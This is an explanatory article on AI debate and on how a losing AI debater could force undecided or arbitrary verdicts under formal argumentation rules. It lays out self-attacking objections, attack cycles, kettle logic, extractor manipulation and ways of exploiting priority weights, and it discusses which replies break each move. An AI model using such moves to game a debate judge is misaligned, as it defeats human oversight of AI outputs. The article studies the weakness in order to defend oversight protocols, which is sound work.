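# AI debaters building attack cycles to force undecided or arbitrary verdicts

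## How a debate becomes a graph of attacks, and how the graph gives a verdict

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI models argue over a question in front of a judge weaker than either, and training rewards the model that wins. The judge can choose the winner by overall impression, or can decide only which statements count as objections to which others, and a formal rule then determines the result. Such rules come from argumentation theory, a field between logic and computer science that studies which arguments survive when they conflict.

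Such a rule sometimes returns no clear verdict, and a losing debater may be able to cause this on purpose. For example, suppose two models, Alice and Bob, are debating where a user should go on holiday. Bob recommends Bali and has answered every objection so far. On the last turn Alice says, "Neither Bob's recommendation nor this objection to it can be relied on." Her objection attacks both Bob's recommendation and itself. If the judge records both attacks and applies the most cautious of the standard rules, the verdict on Bali changes from "accepted" to "undecided". If undecided counts as a draw, Alice avoids losing even though nobody has reason to believe her objection.

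Proofs show how the standard rules treat such sentences, but whether models would learn to produce them has to be inferred, because no published experiment appears to have trained AI debaters against this kind of verdict.

### Debate as a game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a game. Two debaters see a question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and names the winner. The game is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

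The holiday debate is their example, except for Alice's last sentence. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

The case for debate depends on the empirical claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, models that train by playing against each other should end up telling the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues supported the idea with an analogy from complexity theory. If a fast algorithm replaces the human judge, optimal debate can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. If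 the algorithm only checks a proposed answer, with no opponent to criticise it, it can settle questions in NP, a class that most researchers believe is much smaller.

They also ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of each picture, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the honest side won 88.9% of the games. The liar did better when it didn't have to commit to one digit and any wrong guess by the judge counted as its win. The honest side then won only 74.4%.

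The same paper contains an early version of the worry about undecided verdicts. Some questions are too hard for a short debate, and an honest debater would admit it. Irving and colleagues therefore wanted the judge to reward a debater who pleads ignorance, but only one who successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. They also saw that debate is useless if the best strategy is always to argue that nobody can know anything for certain. Alice's last sentence amounts to a plea of ignorance without an argument to justify it. In the original game it would probably fail, since the judge has to name a winner and can ignore a silly remark. A formal rule can't dismiss a remark for being silly, and it can leave the debate undecided.

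### Why anyone would compute the verdict

One reason to decide debates by a formal rule is that judges make mistakes. Irving and colleagues feared that people would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and the evidence since then is mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged debates about little-known developments in science and technology. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while hearing a single advocate argue for one answer produced no gain. When AI models judged, the result depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.26% to 78.95%, though the drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

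These debaters were not trained to win. Training rewards debaters for finding the judge's weaknesses, and Carro and colleagues cite an experiment in which debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit it, even as accuracy on mathematical problems rose. They also had both debaters write at the same time, because earlier work had found that judges favoured whoever spoke second. Restricting debaters to true statements does not help, since, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out, the framing of truthful evidence can shape how a judge interprets it.

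*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a debate protocol as a set of rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the judge should evaluate their arguments. A formal rule for scoring attacks fits that description. The judge answers small questions, such as whether one statement defeats another, and the rule computes the verdict from the answers. There is some evidence that AI judges are better at these small questions. *GRASP* (2026), a method for ranking arguments by their interactions, started from the finding that language models give unstable results when they rank arguments directly. In a test on 152 human-written pairs of a point and its counterpoint, six models scored how strongly one argument attacks another. The real counterpoints scored 0.756 on average, much higher than other arguments aimed at the same points.

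A graph of attacks is also easier to inspect than an overall impression of the debate. *ArgRE* (2026), a system that settles conflicts between software requirements, lets an expert remove an attack they disagree with and see the new outcome in under a second.

It is less clear whether formal scoring gives better answers. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) compared several methods on six collections of human debates, including Supreme Court arguments and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. Asking a language model who won gave 74.38% accuracy. ArgLLM, an existing method, builds a tree of supporting and attacking arguments and computes a strength for the main claim. It reached at most 65.69%. The paper's own method, which ties the arguments to the actual speakers, reached 78.41%, only 1.42 points above the best result without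 formal argumentation. Both formal methods compute strengths between 0 and 1 instead of sorting arguments into accepted and rejected, so the comparison tests the general idea more than the rules discussed here, though it does suggest that the quality of the graph limits how well a formal rule can perform.

### The attack graph

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung invented this kind of graph in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). He wanted a precise account of the old saying that the one who has the last word laughs best. His argumentation framework, or attack graph, consists of a set of arguments and a relation that records which arguments attack which. It leaves out the arguments' content, their quality and who made them.

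In the holiday debate, t is Bob's claim that Bali is the better choice, x is the passport objection, and c is the reply about expedited service. The t stands for "target", the honest debater's claim, whose acceptance decides the debate. An arrow represents an attack, so the graph is x → t, c → x.

Dung then defined which sets of arguments a reasonable person could accept together. A set attacks an argument if at least one of its members attacks it.

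- A set is conflict-free if it attacks none of its own members. An argument that attacks itself can therefore never belong to one.
- A set defends an argument if it attacks every attacker of that argument.
- A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.
- A complete extension is an admissible set that also contains every argument it defends.

A semantics is a rule that takes an attack graph and returns the sets of arguments that can be accepted together, called extensions. The best-known semantics are defined in terms of complete extensions. Grounded semantics returns the smallest complete extension, preferred semantics returns the largest ones, and stable semantics returns those that attack every argument outside them.

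Given an extension, an argument is labelled accepted if it belongs to the extension, rejected if a member of the extension attacks it, and undecided otherwise. *Abstract Argumentation Frameworks and Their Semantics*, a handbook chapter by Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, gives an equivalent test that is often quicker to use. A labelling corresponds to a complete extension exactly when each argument is accepted if and only if all its attackers are rejected, and rejected if and only if at least one of its attackers is accepted.

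Some semantics return several extensions for one graph, and the label of t may differ between them. Kampik's *Kettle Logic in Abstract Argumentation* follows custom in calling an argument sceptically accepted if it belongs to every extension and credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one. A split verdict occurs when t belongs to some extensions but not others.

Deciding who won the debate takes a further step, a verdict rule that turns accepted, rejected, undecided or split into a win, a loss or a draw. Dung's theory does not supply one, so designers have to choose their own. Lara, a language for scientific claims presented in *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), calls a claim "contested" when none of the arguments for it is accepted and some remain undecided. That is a sensible thing to tell a scientist, but in a zero-sum game designers still have to decide how to score a contested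 claim.

### Computing the grounded extension

Grounded semantics is the most cautious of the standard rules, and a judge can compute it by hand. The judge starts with an empty set, adds every argument that the current set defends, and repeats until the set stops growing. If F(S) is the set of arguments that S defends, the holiday debate runs as follows.

- F(∅) = {c}. The empty set attacks nothing, so it defends only arguments with no attackers. Nobody has answered Bob's point about expedited service, so c goes in.
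- F({c}) = {c, t}. The only attacker of t is x, and c attacks x. The set now defends t.
- F({c, t}) = {c, t}. Nothing changes, and the procedure stops.

The grounded extension is {c, t}, so x is rejected. Before Bob's reply, the only attack in the graph was x → t, and the same procedure accepted x and rejected t. The reply restores t indirectly, by defeating its only attacker, x. Argumentation theorists call this reinstatement.

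If Alice found a good answer to c, the verdict on each earlier argument would flip again. Bench-Capon points out in *Dilemmas and Paradoxes* that if you number the arguments in a chain from the unattacked end, the odd ones stand and the even ones fall. So the debater with the last word wins, as long as the opponent has no reply to it.

Alice's closing sentence, s, adds two attacks, s → s and s → t. The first step again gives {c}. At the second step, t has two attackers, and c attacks only one of them. The other is s, which only s attacks, and no conflict-free set can contain s. So no admissible set defends t, and the procedure stops at {c}. The passport objection is still rejected, but t and s are both undecided. The attacks s → s and s → t leave t and s undecided even without the passport exchange, and we call that smaller graph Graph 1.

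Bob can no longer win with the ordinary answers to the objection, because they were all directed at x. A new, unanswered attack on s would restore t. Without one, s remains in the graph and blocks the verdict, even though no extension accepts it.

### Without cycles there is nothing to exploit

Unlike the passport exchange, Graph 1 contains a cycle, which is a chain of attacks that leads back to where it began. A self-attack is a cycle with a single step. Dung proved that a graph with no endless backward chain of attackers has exactly one complete extension, which is also its grounded extension, its only preferred extension and its only stable extension. A finite graph can have such a chain only if it contains a cycle, so these four rules agree on every finite graph without one. Baroni and colleagues add semi-stable, ideal and CF2 semantics, three later proposals, to that list.

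In a finite graph without cycles, a walk backwards from any argument to an attacker, then to an attacker of that attacker, and so on, must end at an argument that nothing attacks. In every complete extension, that argument is accepted and everything it attacks is rejected. Removing all of these arguments leaves a smaller finite graph without cycles, so the same step can be repeated until every argument has a label. Each label is forced, so the graph has only one complete extension.

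Naive semantics is an exception to this agreement. It ignores the direction of attacks and returns every conflict-free set that can't be enlarged without creating a conflict, so on the passport chain it would allow {x} as well as {c, t}. It would be a strange way to judge a debate, and Kampik treats it as a tool for building other semantics.

The theorem means that, as long as the attacks form no cycle, a debater who adds objections can change who wins but cannot produce an undecided or split verdict under any of the rules on that list. Some designers make cycles impossible from the start. One of the methods in Han and colleagues weighs retrieved pieces of evidence against each other and lets each item attack only less credible ones. Credibility falls with every step, so no chain of attacks can return to its start.

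An undecided or arbitrary verdict requires a cycle of attacks, but not every cycle produces one. Baroni and colleagues give the example a → b, b → c, c → b. Although b and c attack each other, nothing attacks a, so a is accepted, b is rejected and c is accepted. A debater who wants an undecided verdict therefore needs a cycle that no accepted argument breaks from outside.

### Even cycles leave a choice, odd cycles leave none

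Suppose Alice's objection is that the passport office needs six weeks, and Bob replies that it needs two. These claims contradict each other, so the judge records an attack in each direction (c ↔ x), with x → t as before. This is Graph 2. The set {c} defends itself against x, and {x} defends itself against c, so a reasonable person could hold either. Accepting c reinstates t, while accepting x defeats t. Grounded semantics starts from unattacked arguments. Graph 2 has none, so grounded semantics accepts nothing and leaves t undecided.

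A ring of three behaves differently. Let a → b, b → c and c → a, where c is now a member of the ring. If a is accepted, b is rejected. Since b is c's only attacker, c must then be accepted, but c attacks a. Starting from b or c leads to the same contradiction. The only admissible set is therefore the empty one, and every member of the ring is undecided. If we add b → t, t is undecided too. This is Graph 3, which comes from Kampik's example of an agent adding two arguments to a debate in which t was accepted. The two arguments complete the ring and make t undecided.

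Whether the arguments in an isolated cycle can be alternately labelled accepted and rejected depends on the cycle's length. An even cycle allows exactly two such labellings, but in an odd cycle the last label clashes with the first. Bench-Capon calls even cycles dilemmas and odd cycles paradoxes, and illustrates both with people accusing each other of lying. If John and Mary each say the other's statement is false, a listener can believe either one. If Mary denies John's statement, John denies Robin's and Robin denies Mary's, a listener who believes Mary has no reason to reject Robin's statement, which contradicts hers. A single speaker can also create a paradox, as when John says "Everything I, John, say is false". Alice's closing sentence is similar.

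In real graphs the two patterns can overlap. *Rashomon Memory* (2026) describes an AI memory system in which several perspectives propose readings of the same events, and grounded semantics is used to choose among them. When three perspectives all attack one another, the graph contains rings of three, but each perspective also attacks both of its attackers. Each perspective is therefore a preferred extension on its own, while the grounded extension is empty. The designers instruct the perspectives to attack only for a genuine reason tied to the query, since a perspective that attacks everything reduces the system to mutual conflict. The paper concedes that whether a language model reliably obeys that instruction is an empirical question. The perspectives in this system at least have no reward for ignoring it.

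## Where attack cycles can enter an AI debate

A debater can build an attack cycle only if the protocol lets a chain of attacks lead back to the statement where it started. Several well-studied protocols don't allow this, because the debaters narrow their dispute to one small question, the judge answers it, and nobody draws an attack graph. Cycles become possible when debaters can attack any statement, or when a model infers afterwards which statements attacked which.

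### Recursive debate has no way back

Irving and colleagues describe a debate that narrows. Alice claims to know how many prime numbers lie below a huge number x, too many for a judge to count. She must also say how many lie below x/2, which commits her to a count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and so on until a single number remains and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range of a million numbers takes about 20 splits. Every dispute concerns a smaller range than the last, so the debaters can never return to an earlier one.

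Most claims are harder to split than a range of numbers. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (October 2026) presents a protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. The protocol addresses the "obfuscated arguments problem", where a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that the opponent can't efficiently refute. Alice defends a claim and Bob looks for errors. Each round has three steps.

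1. Alice splits the current claim into sub-claims and states whether each is true. A rule that everyone agreed on beforehand, called the aggregator, combines her answers. If the result contradicts what she said about the claim, she loses.
2. Bob checks how easily errors in the sub-claims could overturn the conclusion. If this sensitivity exceeds an agreed limit, ρ, he objects and Alice loses.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, favouring those that matter more to the conclusion, and the next round is about that sub-claim.

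After d rounds the judge answers the remaining sub-claim directly, and Alice wins if the judge agrees with her about it.

Suppose Alice claims that a statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to believe this if most of the relevant published papers support it. She says that two-thirds of them do. If her conclusion is false, no more than half of them do, so she has misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the papers she counted as support (1/6 ÷ 2/3 = 1/4). If Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching a lie. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, one false description is enough to reverse the majority, and Bob may have to check all 50. The sensitivity objection lets him win against such a narrow majority.

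The exact measure is called fractional block sensitivity. Each sub-claim gets a weight tᵢ of zero or more, chosen so that every set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion weighs at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that achieves this. It is 4 when two-thirds of the papers support Alice and 50 when 50 out of 99 do. Bob picks one sub-claim, with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she lied about form a set that would overturn it, so they weigh at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ.

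Over d rounds, the chance of catching a false claim is at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, that bound is 1 in 64, so about 300 repetitions would catch the false claim with 99% probability. If each split has 99 sub-claims, checking every branch would take almost a million final questions.

### Circular reasoning in a recursive debate

No attack in this protocol runs back to an earlier claim, so a circular argument can't leave the verdict undecided. Judging from the rules, though, it can still do damage. Suppose Alice "splits" her claim into a single sub-claim that restates it. Her answers are consistent, the sensitivity is 1, the lowest possible, and Bob can only pick that sub-claim. If Alice does this every round, the debate still ends on time, but the judge faces the original question with no help. The proof that Bob can catch a lie assumes that the judge answers the last question correctly,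 which there is no reason to expect here.

The protocol's remedy is to let the aggregator reject a split, which makes the debater who proposed it lose. A rule against restating the claim would stop the simplest circular argument. A longer circle would be harder to catch, because Alice could support her claim with a reworded version, then support that version with the original. The aggregator examines one split at a time, so it would need a record of the earlier claims to detect the circle.

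A losing debater might also try to stall until the debate ends. Irving and colleagues considered a debate about who wins a long game, in which Alice says the game will take more than 100 moves to resolve. She then has to show this by delaying her defeat for 100 moves while Bob tries to win sooner. Stalling this way takes more work than making a self-attacking objection, which takes only one sentence.

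### How attacks come to form a cycle

A formal rule needs a graph of the attacks between statements. The simplest way to draw one is to number the statements in the order the debaters made them and let each statement attack only earlier ones. Every attack then goes from a higher number to a lower one, so the graph can't contain a cycle.

Many systems that compute verdicts from arguments written by language models arrange the arguments in a tree, where each one bears only on its parent. *ARGORA* (2026) does this, and so does *ARBITRA* (2026), which identifies hackers' techniques in security reports. The debate method of Han and colleagues also gives each argument a single parent. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compares models' rankings of arguments with a numerical scoring rule defined only for graphs without cycles. None of this work needs a rule for handling cycles.

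A cycle needs at least one attack on a later statement, on a statement made at the same time, or on the attacking statement itself. Alice's closing sentence in the holiday debate attacks itself. A general remark can easily attack a later statement. Suppose Alice says early on, "Nothing the passport office publishes about its own speed can be trusted," and Bob later cites the office's audited figures to show that it can be. His reply attacks her remark, which already applies to the figures he cites. If the judge compares statements in both directions, the two attack each other.

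Plain contradictions also create cycles, as the two claims about passport times did in Graph 2. If the designer records each claim as attacking the other, every unresolved contradiction becomes a cycle unless another rule picks a direction, such as one that lets only the more credible claim attack.

Cycles can also form between separate branches of a debate. Suppose Alice objects that Bali is too expensive, and Bob replies that the user can go in the rainy season, when prices fall. In another branch, Alice objects that it rains too much, and Bob replies that the user can go in the dry season. Each branch looks fine alone, but Bob's replies conflict. A judge who allows attacks across branches will record a mutual attack between them. In this case the judge probably should, since otherwise Bob could win with two replies that can't both hold. Banning attacks between branches would therefore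 prevent some cycles but would also hide real inconsistencies.

All of this assumes that somebody decides which attacks exist, which nobody does in ordinary AI debates. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the debaters wrote three rounds of free prose, with instructions to counter each other's critiques and never concede, and then a judge chose the winner. To score such a debate formally, a model would first have to extract the graph from the text. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that finds the attacks and supports in the raw text of a debate and computes a strength for each argument. Unless the designer adds a rule about order, an extractor can draw attacks in any direction. A debater could learn to phrase objections so that the extractor finds more attacks.

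### What happened when ArgRE allowed cycles

The best measurements of how protocol rules affect the graph come from *ArgRE*, although it is not a debate in the sense used here. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) distinguishes debate before a judge from discussion among several models to improve an answer, and ArgRE is closer to the second. In ArgRE, five AI agents negotiate the requirements for a piece of software, each arguing for a single concern such as safety, efficiency or energy use. The researchers tested it with GPT-4o mini on five projects: the perception system of a self-driving car, a cash machine, a library system, a roll-call system and a bookkeeping system. They ran each project with three random seeds and averaged the results.

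The agents negotiate in pairs for up to three rounds. A language model then sorts what they said into proposals, critiques and refinements, and fixed rules determine the attacks between them.

- A critique attacks the proposal it rejects.
- A refinement attacks the earlier proposal it replaces.
- A refinement attacks the critique it resolves.

These attacks all point backwards in time, so they can't form a cycle. A language model could also suggest attacks between arguments from different negotiations, but the researchers kept only those with a confidence of at least 0.85, and none reached that threshold.

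One of the paper's examples shows how much a single attack can matter even without a cycle. The safety agent wants to allow 500 milliseconds for checking the car's sensors. The efficiency agent objects that everything must finish within 30. After two refinements they agree on a design with a fast check and a slower one in the background. The graph also contains an attack from the efficiency agent's final agreement to its own first objection. With that attack, grounded semantics accepts the original 500-millisecond proposal alongside the design that replaced it. Without it, the objection stands and the original proposal falls. (A later stage of the system merges the old proposal into the new one, so the oddity does no harm there.)

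The researchers measured how much of a graph lies in cycles with a cyclicity index, which is the share of arguments that belong to a group of two or more in which every member can reach every other by following attacks. The pairwise negotiations always scored 0. Graph 1 would also score 0, even though its target is undecided, because the index ignores self-attacks. Anyone who used the index to detect stalling would therefore miss the method that takes the least effort.

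The researchers then added a round of "cross-pair arbitration", in which the system looks for proposals from different negotiations that compete for the same resource, such as computing time. It finds one or two conflicts per project. The two agents responsible then criticise each other's proposals, and the system records an attack in each direction.

| Average per graph | Pairwise only | With arbitration |
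|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 20.4 | 21.8 |
| Attacks | 9.2 | 10.6 |
| Cyclicity index | 0 | 0.25 |
| Accepted under grounded semantics | 12.4 | 9.6 |
| Accepted under preferred semantics | 12.4 | 13.4 |

The index ranged from 0.20 for the bookkeeping system to 0.29 for the car. In the car project, the efficiency agent's fast design conflicted with the energy agent's limit on power. Under grounded semantics, the system accepted neither and left the decision to a human. Under preferred semantics, either side could stand, and priority weights made the system keep the fast design. The requirements covered 84.7% of the applicable regulatory clauses before arbitration. Afterwards, the accepted requirements covered 78.3% under grounded semantics and 86.2% under preferred.

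The priority weights would be a weak point in a competitive debate. When several preferred extensions exist, ArgRE adds up the weights of the arguments in each and picks the extension with the highest total. If all the weights are equal, as they were in four of the five projects, the extension with the most arguments wins. A debater who had created a mutual attack could then change the result in its favor by adding harmless arguments that fit only its own side.

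The averages don't fit together perfectly. A mutual attack consists of two attacks, one in each direction, yet arbitration raised the average number of attacks by only 1.4. Two separate mutual attacks would put only four arguments into cycles, about 18% of an average graph, unless other attacks joined them into larger cycles. Differences between runs may explain part of the mismatch. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size because Dung's theory predicts the direction.

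Cycles also appeared when the researchers kept the same protocol but made the extraction less strict, lowering the confidence the model needed to record an attack between negotiations from 0.85 to 0.50. In the car project, this added 18 attacks and raised the index to 0.32, slightly more than arbitration had. The test used only one seed, but it suggests that the extractor's settings can matter as much as the rules of the debate.

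None of this shows agents stalling. The arbitration rule created mutual attacks by design, and according to the paper, its cycles came from changes to the protocol or the threshold, not from the natural course of a negotiation. The agents had no verdict to avoid and were not rewarded for leaving one undecided.

### Models that attack each other freely

*Rashomon Memory* comes closer to a debate in which models could build attack cycles themselves. Its perspectives, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.6, may attack any rival interpretation they consider misleading, and no rule requires an attack to have an answer. However, it is a memory system rather than a contest. No published AI debate system appears to combine this freedom with a reward for winning.

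The researchers gave a record of dealings with one client to three perspectives, concerned with client relations, risk and finance, and asked them four questions. In answering three of the questions, the perspectives made zero, two and three attacks. On the last question, how to prepare for a quarterly review, each perspective attacked both of the others, so the grounded extension was empty. Language models can therefore produce a fully circular graph without being forced to, even when told to attack only for a good reason. Four questions are far too few to show how often this would happen, and the researchers saw no sign of indiscriminate attacks. The empty extension was also useful here, because the right preparation depended on what the team cared about most.

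The question with three attacks, which was how much risk the client posed, is more worrying for debate. The risk perspective attacked the finance and relationship perspectives, and neither attacked it, so it won outright. The finance perspective also attacked the relationship perspective. If the finance perspective had attacked the risk perspective in return, every argument would have had an attacker, and grounded semantics would have left all three undecided. In a debate that scored undecided as a draw, that one extra attack would have saved the finance perspective from losing.

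## How a losing debater can build a cycle, and which replies break it

Suppose Alice is losing. Bob's claim t is accepted in the graph, and he can answer every objection she has. In each of the eight small graphs below, she adds one or two arguments that stop t from being safely accepted under at least one of the standard rules. Every letter except t is redefined in each graph.

| Graph | Already on the table | Alice adds | New attacks |
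|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t | s | s → s, s → t |
| 2 | t, c | x | x → t, c ↔ x |
| 3 | t, a | b, c | a → b, b → c, c → a, b → t |
| 4 | t, a, b, with a → b | c, d | b → d, d → a, a → c, c → t |
| 5 | t, a, b, c, with a → t, b → a, c → a | d, e | d → b, e → c, d ↔ e |
| 6 | t, a, b, with a ↔ b | c, d | a ↔ c, b ↔ d, c ↔ d, c → t, d → t |
| 7 | any graph that accepts t | z | z → z |
| 8 | t | b, z | t ↔ b, b → z, z → z |

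Alice supplies only the sentences, so for each graph we need to check whether ordinary statements could lead a judge to record the attacks in the last column.

### One objection is enough

In Graph 1, Alice makes statement s, "Nothing said in this debate can be trusted." Because she says it in the debate, s attacks itself as well as t. If the judge records only the self-attack, t is unaffected. If the judge records only the attack on t, s is an unanswered objection and t is rejected, which is worse for Bob than if the judge had also recorded the self-attack.

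Graph 2 needs only an ordinary contradiction. It is the earlier one about passport times, except that Bob first claims expedited service takes two weeks (c), and Alice answers that it takes six (x). She may believe her claim. The move works only if the judge finds x at least as credible as c. Otherwise the judge can drop the attack from x to c, and c defeats x.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of attack that help explain the difference between these graphs. A rebutting attack gives a reason to deny a conclusion. In an example from *Justification and Defeat* (Pollock 1994), Smith says it is raining and Jones, who is equally reliable, says it is a fine sunny day. Each conclusion denies the other, so the attack runs both ways, as in Graph 2. An undercutting attack targets the step from a reason to its conclusion. An object looking red is a reason to think it is red, unless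 red lights are shining on it. The lights don't show that the object is some other colour. The object's appearance is not evidence against the report about the lights, so this attack runs one way.

ASPIC+, a framework for building attack graphs from arguments with premises and inference steps, includes rebutting and undercutting attacks and adds a third kind, undermining, which attacks a premise. According to Prakken (2025), in *Computational Argumentation*, a rebutting or undermining attack fails if the part it targets is strictly stronger than the attacker, while an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of strength. A judge who ranks claims by credibility can therefore break the cycle in Graph 2, but that ranking has no effect on a cycle of undercutting attacks.

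Alice's sentence in Graph 1 is an undercutting attack. She claims that a debater's word is no reason to believe anything, without mentioning Bali. Her attack should therefore count against t only if t depends on Bob's word. If Bob has backed his claim with a document that the judge can open, the judge has little reason to record s → t.

### How an argument comes to attack itself

In the logic of *A Plausibility Semantics for Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (2014), an argument attacks itself exactly when its premises are inconsistent. ASPIC+ also allows an argument to undercut one of its own steps, as in Prakken's example of a witness called John.

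1. John says that John is not credible.
2. Witnesses usually tell the truth, so John is not credible.
3. The rule about witnesses doesn't apply to witnesses who are not credible, so it doesn't apply to step 2.

Prakken thinks a self-defeating argument should keep some force. Suppose John says that he isn't credible and also that the suspect stabbed the victim. If the judge rejected outright the self-defeating argument that John isn't credible, nothing would count against his testimony about the stabbing. Bench-Capon reaches the same conclusion about a John who says that everything he says is false. He argues that it would be odd to believe John about his place of birth merely because John's confession defeats itself.

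Pollock took the other side in *Self-Defeating Arguments*, warning that under the obvious rules, unexpected interactions with self-defeating arguments would defeat almost all reasoning that is open to revision. Under his own definitions, which Koons (2025) summarises in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*, a self-defeating argument is defeated outright and can no longer affect others, which would make Alice's sentence harmless. Arguments caught in an unresolved conflict, like Smith's and Jones's, are only "provisionally" defeated and remain "infectious".

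The examples about John are convincing because his confession about his own reliability discredits only his own statements. But Alice's sentence is supposed to discredit Bob. Her admission that she can't be trusted is no evidence about him, so a judge could agree with Prakken about John and still refuse to record s → t.

Some objections look self-defeating but are legitimate. Caminada's *Dialogues and HY-arguments* gives the example of a trader who says that some goods must have arrived because they were ordered three months ago. The opponent answers that if they had arrived, there would be a customs declaration, and the information system shows none. A simple formalisation treats "the goods have arrived" as one of the opponent's own conclusions. The opponent then seems to claim both that a declaration exists and that it doesn't, so the formalisation rejects the objection as incoherent.

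Caminada calls these "hang yourself" arguments, because they use a claim's own consequences against it. He lets a debater borrow the other side's conclusions to attack them, but not to establish anything new. Every borrowed claim must appear in the argument under attack. Under these rules, a judge could admit the customs objection without admitting Alice's sentence, which contradicts itself without borrowing anything from Bob.

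### Contradictions that spread

In a system that builds arguments automatically, a contradiction can also damage unrelated claims, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose Alice cites one forecast of rain in Alaska and another of no rain there. If the system applies every rule of classical logic, it can combine the two forecasts into an argument that Bali is the worse choice. Each forecast attacks this combined argument, but the forecasts also attack each other, so grounded semantics accepts neither. Unless the system ranks the combined argument below t, the argument for Bali, no accepted argument defends t against it.

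Prakken calls this contamination, or trivialisation. The problem is easy to miss because no single argument in the resulting graph attacks itself. Such a system violates non-interference, a principle stated in *Relevance in Structured Argumentation* (2018). Under this principle, adding information that shares no vocabulary with a question and its evidence must not change whether the conclusion follows.

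*Reasoning by Cases in Structured Argumentation* (2017) avoids the problem by filtering out inconsistent arguments. Prakken describes another remedy, a variant of ASPIC+ that he developed with Grooters. It applies the rules of classical logic only to consistent sets of statements and forbids chaining those rules. The ban on chaining is needed because steps that each start from consistent statements can together use both sides of a contradiction. Without it, the system could infer "it will rain in Alaska or Bali is the worse choice" from "it will rain in Alaska", then add "it will not rain in Alaska" and infer "Bali is the worse choice".

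A judge that compares whole statements and records only the conflicts it finds doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't derive new arguments from old ones. The problem arises when a designer adds a logic engine, perhaps to make the scoring more rigorous.

### Kettle logic

Graph 3 requires two new arguments that conflict with each other. People call this pattern kettle logic, after a story by Freud. A man borrows a kettle from a neighbour, who later complains that it has holes. The man replies that it had no holes when he returned it, that it already had holes when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it.

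Kampik defined the idea formally. A debater adds a set of arguments that is not conflict-free, and this makes the target worse off. No conflict-free subset would have had the same effect. The definition has three variants, which differ in how the target's position changes.

- In rejection kettle logic, the target goes from belonging to every extension to belonging to none.
- In credulous kettle logic, it goes from belonging to every extension to missing from at least one.
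- In credulous rejection kettle logic, it goes from belonging to at least one extension to belonging to none.

"Rejection" is a slightly misleading name, because a target that belongs to no extension may be undecided.

Freud's own story doesn't meet the definition. Each of the man's three excuses would defeat the complaint by itself, so he gains nothing by being inconsistent. Alice's sentence in Graph 1 does meet it, because a self-attacking argument is already a set with a conflict in it, and its only conflict-free subset is the empty set. In Graph 2, Alice adds a single argument that is consistent with itself, so a rule against inconsistent utterances wouldn't prohibit her move.

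### How Graph 3 works

Suppose Bob has said that, according to a guidebook, a travel blog invents its stories (a). Nobody has cited the blog yet, so a attacks nothing, and both a and t are accepted. Alice can add two statements.

- b: "The blog reports that Bali's beaches are closed and that the travellers' forum is full of fake posts."
- c: "Posts on the travellers' forum show that the guidebook can't be relied on."

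If the losing debater adds only b, the guidebook's warning (a) defeats it, and t survives. If she adds only c, it defeats a, but t still survives because nothing attacks it. If she adds both, a attacks b, b attacks c, and c attacks a. None of the three arguments in this cycle can be accepted, so no accepted argument defeats b, and its attack on t leaves t undecided.

Alice needed to build only part of the cycle because Bob himself had introduced statement a, which completes it. A judge who examined only her statements would therefore find a conflict between b and c but no cycle.

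The conflict between b and c weakens Alice's position. Without the attack b → c, nothing would attack c, so c would defeat a, b would stand, and t would be rejected. Alice therefore wins outright if the judge fails to notice that her two sources disagree. The same is true in Graph 5. Bob has good reason to point out the inconsistency, but in these graphs doing so only turns his loss into an undecided verdict.

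Kampik used Graph 3 to prove that grounded, complete, preferred and stable semantics are all vulnerable to all three variants, even without self-attacking arguments. The proof shows that a suitable position exists, but not that a losing debater will often find one. Bench-Capon warns that plausible cycles are hard to construct, because conflicts between conclusions or premises tend to produce attacks in both directions. The blog, the forum and the guidebook avoid mutual attacks only because each one discredits another source without contradicting what that source says, as in his example of John, Mary and Robin. To build such a cycle, Alice has to find three real sources that discredit one another in a circle, or invent them and have a judge who doesn't check.

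### Three more moves that use two arguments

Graph 4 splits Alice's remark about the blog into two arguments, b and c. Earlier in the debate, she quoted the blog's claim that the forum is full of fake posts (b), and Bob's guidebook defeated it (a). She now adds the blog's report that Bali's beaches are closed (c) and the forum's case against the guidebook (d). If she adds only c, the guidebook defeats it. If she adds only d, it completes a cycle of a, b and d, but nothing attacks t. If she adds both, the cycle leaves a undecided, and a was t's only defence against c. This again requires the judge to accept every attack between the sources in one direction only.

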